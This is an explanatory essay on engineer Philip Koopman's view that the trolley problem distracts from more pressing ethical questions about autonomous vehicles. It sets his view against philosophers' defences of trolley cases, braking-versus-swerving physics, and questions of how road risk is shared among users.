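# Philip Koopman on the trolley problem and the ethics of autonomous vehicles

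## What Koopman said about the trolley problem, and when

Philip Koopman is an engineer who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles (AVs), cars in which a computer does all the driving and no person, on board or remote, is responsible for it from moment to moment. He was the principal technical contributor to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems published in 2020, and *Philip Koopman*, a biographical page by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, credits him with originating it. He is now faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026), which reported on a conference talk of his in June. William Widen, who has written several papers with him, is a law professor at the University of Miami and a former corporate and securities lawyer.

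Since at least 2019, Koopman has argued that the trolley problem takes up attention that other ethical questions about AVs need more. In the usual version of this puzzle from moral philosophy, someone must decide whether it is permissible to send a runaway trolley towards one person to spare five. Many writers have replaced the person making that choice with a car's software.

### From the trolley to the car

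The English philosopher Philippa Foot devised the trolley problem in 1967 for a paper about abortion, as Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* recounts. The driver of a runaway trolley can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto a track where there is one. Foot wanted to know whether harming someone on purpose is morally the same as letting harm happen, so she compared the driver with people who could save several lives only by killing someone who was in no danger. Most readers think the driver may steer but the others may not kill. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody either way and so may kill the fewest, while a doctor who kills a healthy patient for organs breaks a strict duty not to kill in order to meet a weaker duty to give aid.

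The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made that explanation harder to defend in a 1985 *Yale Law Journal* article, in which the person who chooses is a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, yet most people still think it permissible to turn the trolley. Thomson leaned towards a different account, that one may divert an existing danger from five people to one but may not create a new danger to save the five. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) continued the dispute with the case of a surgeon who has five dying children to save. The paper is about whether attacking a person directly differs in itself from harming her as a side effect, apart from the very different odds of harm and benefit that often accompany the two.

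In Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues' *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a magazine roundtable, Widen insisted on this history and distinguished the trolley case from the trolley problem. A trolley case is a forced choice between two actions, each certain to kill someone different. The trolley problem is to explain why almost everybody accepts pulling the switch but condemns a doctor who harvests one patient's organs to save five, when one person dies for five in both. (Widen credits the name to Thomson's 1985 article, though Thomson had already used it in the title of a 1976 paper.) In his view, much of the writing on the subject wrongly treats the problem as a decision to be made rather than a set of intuitions to be explained.

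*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) lists the few substitutions needed to adapt the trolley problem to cars. The AV replaces the trolley, its pre-programmed software replaces the bystander, and a road with a tunnel, a tall bridge or large trees replaces the track, so that the car cannot pull onto the shoulder. In Goodall's example, a child runs out from behind a rock near a tunnel, too close for the car to brake in time, and the software must either hit the child or steer the car and its occupant into the tunnel entrance. Foot's trolley problem did not put a passenger's life at stake. Surveys that Goodall cites from 2014 and 2016 found people sharply divided over how much risk an AV's passenger should bear to protect pedestrians.

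The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, which Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in October 2018. Visitors to a website at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw pairs of pictures of an AV whose brakes had failed, and picked the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including whether the car swerved or stayed on course, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The project collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan and Indonesia.

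The Moral Machine survey went beyond Foot and Thomson. As Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the Koopman and colleagues roundtable, only the number of victims matters in a trolley case, while in the Moral Machine it also matters who they are. Widen accepted the survey as information about how cultures differ but denied that anyone could get ethics from a poll. The Axios article *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (February 2019) warned that press coverage of such experiments suggested AVs might face these choices, and so might be adding to public distrust of them.

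### Koopman's statements since 2019

Koopman joined the discussion on 28 May 2019 with a post on his blog titled *Ethical Problems That Matter for Self Driving Cars*. He calls the trolley problem "irrelevant" in the first sentence, then offers a starter list of questions in four groups.

The list opens with road testing. A prototype on a public street endangers pedestrians who never agreed to take part, and Koopman asks whether this amounts to testing on human subjects without their consent. He thought one death was enough to refute the common reply that a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel ready to take over, keeps the risk down. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

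Koopman next considers the ordinary owner who has to supervise a car that mostly drives itself. People do this badly, and warning them that they remain responsible does not make them better at it. He asks when it becomes unethical to hold drivers accountable for a task that would take superhuman attention. In one of his examples, a driver unconsciously learns to fool the car's monitoring system by falling asleep with open eyes, and Koopman asks whether a resulting crash would still be the driver's fault. He also asks whether a fall in the total death rate would justify selling a system that leads to drivers being punished for ordinary human limitations.

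His questions about confidence before deployment respond to researchers at the RAND Corporation, who argued for releasing AVs once they are even slightly safer than human drivers. Koopman complains that hardly anyone discusses what this would mean in practice. He asks whether a company should decide on its own that its car is ready, whether it may rely on the belief that its engineers are smart and worked hard, and whether it is enough to have only 20 percent statistical confidence that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver. He also asks whether governments should divert limited money from known problems, such as drunk driving and unworn seat belts, to support AVs on the promise of later safety.

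Under the heading "How Safe is Safe Enough?" Koopman raises risk homeostasis, the idea that people offset a gain in safety by taking more risk. If AVs drive more safely, there may be pressure to run them faster and in denser traffic until the roads are as deadly as before. He asks whether a company may launch a car with a higher expected death rate than human drivers have, on the assumption that later versions will make up for it. He also asks what change in the mix of victims is tolerable, for instance if fewer passengers and more pedestrians die while the total stays the same. That example trades some lives against others, much as a trolley case does, but the trade is in probabilities across a whole fleet and is made long before any particular emergency.

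Koopman claimed no definitive answers, except for his earlier proposal for safer road testing. In a few lines at the end of *Ethical Problems That Matter for Self Driving Cars*, he gave two reasons for dropping the trolley problem: a safely designed AV should almost never get into a no-win situation, and if it did, it would lack the information or the control to carry out the choice.

He returned to the point in the roundtable that *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society, published in December 2021. Kuipers had researched how robots could represent ethical knowledge, and Widen had studied what AV companies tell investors about their deployment plans. The fourth panelist was Marilyn Wolf, an engineer at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln who works on embedded computer vision. Asked how useful the trolley problem was, Koopman said it had distracted attention from more pressing issues,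 such as governance, meaning how someone decides that an AV may go into service. He granted that the problem is intellectually interesting but objected that it has no bearing on any vehicle engineers can build soon. That is a narrower claim than calling it irrelevant, because the problem could still matter as the technology improves.

Later in the same discussion, Koopman described how the trolley problem might become relevant again. Many developers propose running a separate safety monitor alongside the driving software that learns from examples. Koopman thought such a monitor might include a few ethical guidelines, for instance that it is better to crash into a utility pole and let the car's safety devices protect the passengers than to hit a pedestrian or cyclist. He thought there was plenty of time to work this out while the industry prevented the deaths that can be avoided without such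 ethical reasoning.

His book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* came out in September 2022. Its title repeats the last heading of the 2019 list, and the book has one chapter on deciding when to deploy and another on ethical deployment.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), a paper on criteria for acceptable safety, devotes a passage to the trolley problem. It treats the problem as a deliberate form of risk transfer, in which a designer decides in advance who will bear the harm of an unavoidable crash. Koopman and Widen concede that such choices can raise serious moral questions, but expect them to arise in only a small fraction of mishaps in the near term. If that expectation proves wrong, they add, the computer driver (their name for the system that controls the car in place of a person) probably has much more serious faults.

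They also suggest a stop-gap rule. The car must try to avoid harming anyone. Once its software estimates that harm is reasonably likely, the car may still maneuver to reduce that harm, but it may not endanger anyone whom its existing path would have spared. Under this rule, a car would hit a tree rather than swerve into a single pedestrian, even if swerving would probably save several occupants from severe injury. Koopman and Widen admit that the rule is probably not the best by utilitarian standards, but they argue that nobody agrees what "best" would mean in practice and that engineers could define and build their rule fairly easily. Koopman thus offered a provisional answer to the trolley problem five years after he called it irrelevant.

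Since then he has mostly written about other things. His 2025 book, *Embodied AI Safety*, is about artificial intelligence in physical machines generally, with robotaxis as the example. *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an Embedded.fm podcast episode on the book, lists security, human–computer interfaces and the law of negligence among its subjects. His newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, carried twelve posts between mid-May and mid-July 2025, none with the trolley problem in its title. Three concern Tesla's robotaxi launch in Austin, and a five-part series on the hazards of embodied AI begins with companies that evade accountability. Two months of headlines are a small sample, but they fit the rest of the record. Koopman has seldom returned to the trolley problem, and in 2024 he gave it a small place in a larger scheme.

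### Who had complained before him

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, objected before Koopman did. In early 2012 Smith had himself used a variation of the trolley problem to warn engineers that a crash may have no single right answer, but three years later he thought the discussion had become misdirected. Smith (2015), in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, reports that in late 2014 journalists, regulators and academics asked him "who to kill" more than anything else, and that a working group he belonged to had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation. He proposed asking instead "How safe is safe enough?", meaning how to balance caution and urgency when delay and early mistakes will both lead to deaths. For emergencies he proposed careful driving first, so that dilemmas seldom arise, and then a weighted set of general rules: slow down,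 avoid people, avoid obstacles, stay in the lane. He accepted that such rules would sometimes fail.

Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, thought trolley cases were a reasonable starting point for AV ethics but that the discussion should go beyond them, partly because anyone who found them unrealistic could otherwise dismiss the whole subject. He proposed risk management, which multiplies how bad each possible event would be by its probability, adds up the products for each action open to the car, and compares the totals. Goodall borrowed an example from a Google patent, in which an AV waits behind a large truck that hides the traffic light and could move into the left lane for a better view. In the patent's illustrative figures, a collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian who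 runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, for a penalty of 1. With the other items, the total is 8, or 58 if the car plans to turn right at the light, and the move makes sense only if a view of the light is worth more than that. Whoever sets the magnitudes has made an ethical decision, even though nobody in the example is about to die.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford and had expected to discuss choices between passengers and pedestrians. In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, written soon after the Tempe crash, Himmelreich (2018) says the lab instead spent its meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. A car going faster than walking pace cannot be sure of stopping for a child who runs out at the last second, so driving at any practical speed means accepting some of that risk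 to get people where they are going. Copying human drivers would not help, because researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars drove past black pedestrians as past white ones before they could cross, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. Himmelreich proposed an ethics of such everyday situations, with the answers agreed by a city or a society, because otherwise a few engineers would in effect set policy for every car on the road. Roff (2018) reached a similar conclusion that December in *The folly of trolleys*, which examines the mathematics of how AVs learn and finds many design choices there that matter more morally than trolley cases.

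Much of Koopman's 2019 list was familiar. Smith also asks "how safe is safe enough," in the same words, and Himmelreich also worries about engineers and companies deciding alone. Koopman added a safety engineer's interest in what happens before an AV goes into service, especially to the person who sits behind the wheel of an unfinished system and takes the blame when it fails. Philosophers were growing frustrated too. *Ethical Issues beyond the Trolley Problem* (2022), which introduces part of a collection of essays on AVs, says frustration with "trolleyology" motivated the whole volume, but grants that trolley problems are valuable for stress-testing moral commitments.

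## Why he sets the dilemmas aside, and what critics reply

In his 2019 post, Koopman supported part of his case by quoting the abstract of a psychology paper, which calls trolley problems "too contrived to be of practical use" and unfit to inform engineering or policy. The quotation comes from a draft of the argument that Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and colleagues made in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020). De Freitas, a psychologist, and Anthony, a technology executive, summarized it for Axios in February 2019. They saw no evidence that human drivers ever face an instant, inescapable choice between two deaths, so preparing software for one would not make it safer. AVs learn to track everything around them and to slow down or swerve before they hit anyone. De Freitas and Anthony did find one place for ethics in the software, since developers may train a car to prioritize detecting pedestrians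 over detecting parked cars.

Koopman explained his reasons more fully in the 2021 roundtable. Some depended on what engineers could build at the time, while others would hold for any car.

### What the car can know

In the discussion by Koopman and colleagues, Koopman objected that the trolley problem assumes a car that perceives traffic perfectly and can predict, for instance, how badly a low-speed impact would injure each person it might hit. He thought no car was close to being able to do this.

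Widen was less sure. At Georgia Tech he had seen software that identified pedestrians, at least in a basic way, and assigned a risk to each part of a moving scene. Its users could give any individual whatever weight they liked. He said that if people's phones supplied details a camera cannot see, the nightmare of the Moral Machine did not seem far off.

Koopman answered that a fairly accurate demonstration might be near, but a highly accurate system working in real time and at scale was not. He also asked what would happen once people knew the rules. If the software valued hospital staff highly but recognized only those in scrubs, a nurse in ordinary clothes would not benefit, and other pedestrians would adopt "safety scrub" fashion to improve their odds. Relying on phone data would immediately create a market for faked signals.

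The technical part of this answer still held at the end of 2025. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are involved. Some of these limits depend little on how advanced the technology is. Davnall (2019), a philosopher at Liverpool, points out in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that people block the view of others, so a car that detects two people on the sidewalk may be unable to tell whether a third is standing behind them. Street cameras could help with the count and databases could supply occupations, but a crash takes seconds, so every car would have to gather this information about everybody all the time. Davnall regards that as a massive breach of privacy and, like Koopman, expects pedestrians to cheat.

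All this counts most against dilemmas that specify the victims' ages and jobs. A plain trolley case requires only a rough count of the people at risk, and a car may be able to distinguish an empty sidewalk from a crowded one even if it can't identify anyone's job.

### Slowing down in time

Kuipers offered the roundtable an alternative that every student driver learns, which is to slow down when turning into a narrow street in case something steps out. He called such moments "upstream decision points" and thought that driving skill lay in recognizing them, because a driver who recognizes them rarely has to choose the lesser of two evils. Koopman agreed, saying that a car should be smart enough to stay out of no-win situations. He called this a classic exercise in defensive driving, which means anticipating danger and slowing down or giving room early so that no emergency arises.

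A made-up example shows how much a lower speed can achieve. A child steps into the road 12 meters ahead of a car that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 11.2 m/s (25 mph), the car travels 5.6 meters before it starts to brake, which leaves 6.4 meters when it needs almost 9 to stop. It hits the child at about 6 m/s (13 mph), calculated from v² = v₀² − 2ad, where v is the impact speed, v₀ the speed before braking, a the deceleration and d the distance left. At 8 m/s (18 mph), the car travels 4 meters before braking and 4.6 while braking, so it stops more than 3 meters short of the child. It could stop in time from any speed up to about 9.9 m/s. Driving at 8 m/s instead of 11.2 m/s adds about three and a half seconds per 100 meters of street.

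If the child is 6 meters away instead, the slower car has only 2 meters left to brake in and hits the child at 6 m/s, as the faster car did before. Slowing down makes emergencies rarer and less severe but does not eliminate them, and Koopman wrote only that no-win situations should be "incredibly rare" for a safely designed car. This reason does not depend on the technology of 2019, because it rests mainly on a policy on speed, although better sensors help.

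Critics reply that rare events still happen. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues had already argued in 2016 that even low-probability situations are bound to occur once millions of AVs are on the road (Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* presents their paper with annotations). The philosopher Geoff Keeling, in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), cites a case that caution might not prevent. A bus on a two-lane bridge swerves into the AV's lane, and the AV can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Kuipers, however, expected very few situations to leave only two outcomes. He thought that in most of the ways a scene might unfold, some middle course would do less harm than either extreme.

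### Braking and swerving

Koopman also doubted in 2019 that a car in such a situation would have enough control to carry out a choice. Himmelreich had made a similar point. In Keeling's summary, a car will seldom face a dilemma at speeds low enough for it to make a meaningful choice, and at speeds high enough for a dilemma to arise, it will seldom have the control to choose.

Davnall explains that braking and steering share the tires' limited grip. If a driver demands more grip than the tires have, they slide, and sliding tires grip less than rolling ones. In the illustration with the child 12 meters away, if the faster car used all its grip for steering and none for braking, it would move only about 1.1 meters sideways, just over half its own width, by the time it reached the child. It would still be going at about 25 mph. A real car would move even less, because it can't reach full steering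 force instantly.

Swerving therefore tends to make the impact faster. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A swerving car may also spin and be hit on its side. At 30 mph, a driver's risk of death was 3 percent in frontal impacts and 25 percent in side impacts.

Davnall concludes that when a collision is unavoidable and no other vehicle is involved, the car should always brake in a straight line, whoever is in front of it. This conclusion is weaker when other vehicles are involved. If a truck is coming head-on, braking does little to reduce the force of the collision, and it may be safer to mount the curb first. If a loose tarpaulin blows into the road while a truck is following too closely, gentler braking is better. Davnall still thinks an emergency stop is a good enough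 general policy to be worth considering, but admits that the justification for it is incomplete in these cases.

Regulators leave a little more room. Hölzer describes a United Nations regulation, R157, for cars that keep their lane automatically while a person stays ready to take over. It allows the car to swerve away from an imminent collision on three conditions: this must be at least as safe for everyone as braking, must not cause a collision with anyone in the new path, and must not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably. Such a rule makes sense only if cars can sometimes swerve safely, so Koopman's point about control is now one of degree. Hölzer finds the conditions demanding and wants braking as the default until cars can manage the uncertainties. (Mercedes-Benz employs Hölzer to work on the ethics of automated driving, and a carmaker has reasons to like a simple rule.)

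### A rule for the cases that remain

The rule "always brake" already determines what a car does in a dilemma. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering, considers manufacturers' claim that they program cars to be safe and do not program trolley problems. He thinks that is fair, but notes that a car in an unavoidable collision will still behave in some way, whether somebody designed the behavior or it emerged from rules written for other purposes. Bonnefon and colleagues go further and hold that the software must include decision rules for such situations even if they never arise. That seems too strong, since a general rule such as braking also determines what the car does. But a developer who ignores dilemmas is still choosing how the car will behave in them, without examining the result.

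By 2024, Koopman and Widen had considered these dilemmas. Under their stop-gap rule, a car that predicts it will harm somebody may reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone outside its existing path. In their example of the tree and the pedestrian, that path endangers only the occupants, so the car must stay on course and brake, whether it carries two people or five. It could swerve if the pedestrian were not there.

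The rule gives a stranger result if the pedestrian is in the road and the tree is beside it. Hitting the pedestrian would probably leave the occupants unhurt, so they count as people whom the car's existing path would not harm. Read literally, the rule then forbids the car from steering into the tree if that is likely to injure them. Yet in 2021 Koopman had suggested that hitting a utility pole was better than hitting a pedestrian. The two positions are consistent only if "harm" excludes injuries that seat belts and airbags would keep minor.

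Koopman and Widen describe their rule as aligned with *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of the German government's Ethics Commission. For unavoidable accidents, the commission's rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable," and those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

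Both rules protect the pedestrian beside the tree. They seem to differ when the pedestrian is in the road, because the pedestrian did not put the car there and rule 9 would favor hitting the tree. They may also differ when a car heading for five pedestrians could swerve into one. Koopman and Widen's rule forbids the swerve, but they acknowledge that the commission's sentence about reducing injuries leaves the matter partly open.

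The commission was also more doubtful that anyone could write such a rule. Its rule 5 calls for defensive and anticipatory driving so that dilemmas do not arise, and Koopman cited the report approvingly on this point in 2021. But under rule 8, a real choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation and on unpredictable behavior, so nobody can standardize it or program an answer that is beyond ethical question. A court may decide afterwards that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but was not to blame. The commission did not think designers could program that kind of judgment in advance.

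Although Koopman sets the dilemmas aside, he and Widen proposed a rule that answers a trolley case. If a car replaces Foot's trolley, with five people ahead and one to the side, the car must not turn. But in a study that Hölzer cites, about 90 percent of people thought it permissible to flip the switch. Thomson once shared that view but later gave it up. Koopman and Widen defend their rule mainly on practical grounds.

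Gerdes, who worked with Ford, uses moral and legal reasoning to reach a similar rule, based on the duty of care that drivers owe each other. If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, the car must do all it physically can to avoid a collision. It may cross a double yellow line if nobody is coming, but it must not swerve into an oncoming car whose driver was obeying the law. Gerdes's rule depends on who broke the duty of care, whereas Koopman and Widen's depends on who was already in the path.

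### Personal traits and numbers

Koopman asked the roundtable who would want a machine to decide who lives and who dies based on personal characteristics. His objection is moral, so better sensors can't settle it. The main book on the other side contains largely the same objection.

*Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, argues that society has to face these choices because it can now make them calmly and in advance. Paulo and Kirchmair want broad public debate to settle them. In their method, a policy gains support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and human rights break ties. Their example of a tie is age. The Moral Machine's respondents favored the young, but 61.1 percent of people in a smaller study by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray preferred to treat all ages equally. Moral theories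 are divided too, since a Kantian would ignore age and a utilitarian would usually save the young. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore turn to the human right to equality and conclude that the car should ignore age. On social status, support for saving the person of higher status fell from 79.7 percent to 12.7 percent once Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment.

German law now takes the same position. As Hölzer recounts, a 2021 act requires an accident-avoidance system that reduces harm, puts human life above other interests, and gives no weight to personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

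Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that their most important finding may be that most people want a car to protect the larger group. They report that 81.6 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants still preferred to save more lives when equal treatment was an option. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6 percent preferring equal treatment and 17.9 percent preferring to save more lives. If so, Paulo and Kirchmair lose an important piece of evidence, but *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey study, lists a preference for saving more people among the few results that hold across different surveys.

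Hölzer also objects to how the book uses trolley cases. Paulo and Kirchmair defend them as a "laboratory of the mind" that isolates a moral issue from the complications of real accidents, including the probabilities. But when they advise lawmakers, they insist that probabilities matter. They also assume cars that can drive anywhere and share information about the whole road, which Hölzer considers far too optimistic. In Hölzer's view, most of their recommendations, such as reducing risk, respecting traffic rules and limiting active interference, favor braking. Their recommendation to save the greatest number is harder to reconcile with braking, because a car that always brakes will sometimes hit the larger group.

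### What trolley cases could still be for

Keeling defends trolley cases but does not want to put them into software. In a paper published in March 2019, two months before Koopman's post, Keeling replied to the draft by De Freitas and colleagues that Koopman later quoted. Keeling agrees with much of what Koopman says. Some philosophers have designed crash algorithms, including one that would compare everyone's chances of survival under each maneuver and choose the maneuver that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling agrees that such algorithms fail, because the car will not know those chances and because AV software generally learns its behavior rather than following explicit rules.

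The alternative is to use trolley cases to find out what matters morally, which engineers and others can then take into account in design. The cases can serve this purpose even though they will never happen. Similarly, no gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases.

Keeling tests this on the statement by De Freitas and colleagues that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An AV could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the rest. If only the amount of harm mattered, the AV would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so it must also matter whether a car does harm or merely allows it. The example counts against the view that only the amount of harm matters, but De Freitas and colleagues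 made the weaker claim that avoiding harm is the main safety goal. It fits fairly well with Koopman and Widen's rule, which also forbids creating a new victim to save others.

Another objection is that real driving involves risk, while trolley cases have certain outcomes. Keeling replies that decisions under risk still require values. In the standard model, the car should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the same kind of weighted sum as in Goodall's risk management. Suppose braking leaves a child with a 10 percent chance of dying, while swerving cuts that to 5 percent but gives a bystander a 4 percent chance of dying. If all deaths count equally, swerving is slightly better, at 9 against 10. Trolley cases are a way to argue about whether killing someone who was in no danger should count for more, and by how much. If it counts one and a half times as much, swerving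 scores 11 and braking is better.

Davnall denies that values and risks separate so neatly. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small risk that workers will die, but the argument is over how much to spend on their safety, and nobody can settle it by first asking how many lives a stadium is worth. Davnall also thinks that, for a single car, swerving is so much riskier than braking that the odds will not be close. This is persuasive for the child in the road but less so for the truck coming head-on, where Davnall has no general answer and values could determine the choice.

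Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, doubts Keeling's approach for a different reason. A principle drawn from trolley cases would be useful for cars, but Königs does not think anyone has found one that both explains people's reactions to the cases and is plausible in itself. If he is right, designers should distrust their reactions to particular crashes and reason from more general principles.

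Keeling also responds to Himmelreich's view that society, not moral theory, should choose the values. Keeling grants that public acceptance is necessary but argues that a society could agree on something immoral. The same objection could be made against Koopman's appeal to what people want from a machine, although in his case the public and the moral theories mostly agree.

Keeling does not address Koopman's complaint about wasted attention, which could be true even if trolley cases are useful. Roff had made the same complaint in 2018, writing that the focus on this one problem seemed to blind experts to others. Koopman does not measure how much work went undone. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* found that people are highly sensitive to how researchers frame the dilemmas and the cars' abilities, and warned that two-option trolley problems create unrealistic expectations. This is stronger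 evidence that the public is misinformed than that research was neglected. Hölzer's evidence is more relevant. In late 2025, six years after Koopman's post, Hölzer still described the literature on AV ethics as concentrated on crashes in which a car must distribute unavoidable harm, and cited a 2023 review in which most of the publications did not address technical implementation.

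## How everyday risk is shared among road users

AV companies usually argue that their cars belong on public roads because fewer people will die. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, Koopman and Widen argue that reducing total deaths is necessary but not sufficient, because it also matters who still gets hurt and what kind of driving hurts them.

They call the necessary part positive risk balance, the requirement that an AV cause no more net harm than comparable human driving. Net harm is the expected harm per mile, added up over everyone on the road. The idea comes from the German Ethics Commission, whose rule 2 is slightly stricter because it permits licensing automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If they meet that condition, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable under rule 3.

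### Safer than which driver?

The comparison depends heavily on which human drivers are used as the baseline. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on non-Interstate highways, the most dangerous type of road, is about five times the rate on the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In slides for a talk, Koopman (2024) adds that the rate differs by a factor of 3.4 between US states, and that a 60-year-old is about 3.5 times as safe a driver as a 16-year-old.

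Suppose people die at a rate of 1 on the safest roads, 5 on the most dangerous and 3 on average. An AV that keeps to the safest roads and has a rate of 2 is a third safer than the average driver, but twice as dangerous as the people driving beside it. The cars differ too. Koopman and Widen contrast a new AV on empty city streets in good weather with the average human-driven car, which is 12 years old, lacks recent safety features and is sometimes driven in snow. Whether to count drunk drivers in the human baseline is a policy question, and leaving them out makes the baseline harder to beat.

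Even a careful comparison of death rates can fail to show that a computer driver is worse than a human one. Koopman and Widen imagine AVs with a death rate 10 percent below that of human-driven cars, entirely because every AV has automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. In a made-up example, the ordinary fleet has a rate of 100, a person driving the new car has a rate of 80 because of the brakes, and the computer driver in the same car has a rate of 90. The company can truthfully advertise a 10 percent improvement, although switching on the computer driver raises the risk by an eighth.

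Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with it on than with it off. They say the feature needs constant human supervision, so the figure does not apply to AVs, but it suggests that risk subsidies already exist.

### When one group's risk rises

Koopman and Widen also borrow an example from Goodall, in which AVs kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives, but Goodall thought it might still be unacceptable. It is an example of risk transfer, in which risk rises for one group of road users even if total harm falls. Risk transfer can also happen over time. If companies release immature AVs to make later ones safer, people on the road now bear a risk for the benefit of future road users.

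In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), Koopman imagines a starker case, in which affluent robotaxi riders face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on US roads. Tripling that gives 22,566, still well below the roughly 40,000 road users of all kinds who die in a year. But total deaths would fall only if deaths among other road users dropped by more than 15,044, or about 46 percent, to offset the added pedestrian deaths. For that to happen, robotaxis would have to carry far more people than the affluent few.

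In his other case, every car in the country becomes autonomous overnight, and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. Each of the 10,000 victims is a child in a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by an AV that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman expects the headline about dead schoolchildren to get far more attention than the one about 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks it should.

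Koopman stresses that this is a thought experiment and that he does not expect it to happen. It is as contrived as anything in the Moral Machine. It can still refute the claim that only the total number of deaths matters, because anyone who objects to the outcome for another reason must reject that claim. It can't show that real AVs shift risk onto anybody, or how much of a shift would be too much. It also can't show which feature of the case matters, because Koopman changed several at once: the victims are children, they are on foot, and the car broke the law. Philosophers avoid this problem by varying one feature at a time, and Keeling defended trolley cases as a way to do that.

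Koopman's broader term is "risk hot spot", a pattern of incidents with a common feature, such as the same kind of victim or the same driving error. A hot spot can exist even when no one's risk has risen. In an example from the 2024 paper, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but AVs cause all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs, a fault the company could fix but has not. Koopman points out that AV companies rely on the same idea when they boast that computers never drive drunk, since drunk driving is a hot spot among human drivers.

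Data from one company are evidence against a general shift of risk to people outside the car. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, cites data on more than 220 million miles driven by the robotaxi company Waymo. Pedestrian injuries were 93 percent lower, and crashes with cyclists 84 percent lower, than for human drivers on the same roads. But a small group of pedestrians could still face more risk even if pedestrian injuries fell that much overall.

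### Whom the software misses, and where companies test

In a roundtable with colleagues, Koopman described a possible example. His team found that a widely used computer vision system had trouble detecting people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. In long stretches of slightly noisy video, the system did not detect people in yellow at all, even though they took up much of the picture.

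A system that learns from examples recognizes people only by their resemblance to those in its training data. Wheelchair users seldom appear in randomly collected data, so they are at particular risk. Koopman thought engineers could fix such gaps once they noticed them, but that noticing them was harder. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, including Koopman, had introduced one way to look for them. They altered images in common ways and checked how well several leading systems still detected people.

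The motoring association AAA later found a similar weakness in ordinary cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, the cars avoided no nighttime collisions in AAA's tests in 2019 and 60 percent of them in 2025. Despite this improvement, high-visibility clothing of the kind roadside workers wear helped some cars avoid pedestrians at night but kept others from detecting them at all.

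The evidence on skin color is weaker. According to The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist*, a 2023 preprint reported that detection systems missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones, but Waymos don't use those systems. In a disability-rights brief, Moura (2022) thinks AVs could transform disabled people's access to transportation, but warns of bias in pedestrian detection and the scarcity of disabled people in training and testing data.

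Widen is concerned about where companies test. If a company moves its prototypes from a rich neighborhood to an equally busy poor one, net risk stays the same, but different people bear it. *Highly Automated Vehicles & Discrimination against Low-Income Persons* (Widen, 2022) criticizes laws that allow testing without requiring reasonable insurance. Koopman and Widen credit the article with arguing that injured residents of disadvantaged areas are likely to receive less compensation than people elsewhere. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore have a reason to test in those areas.

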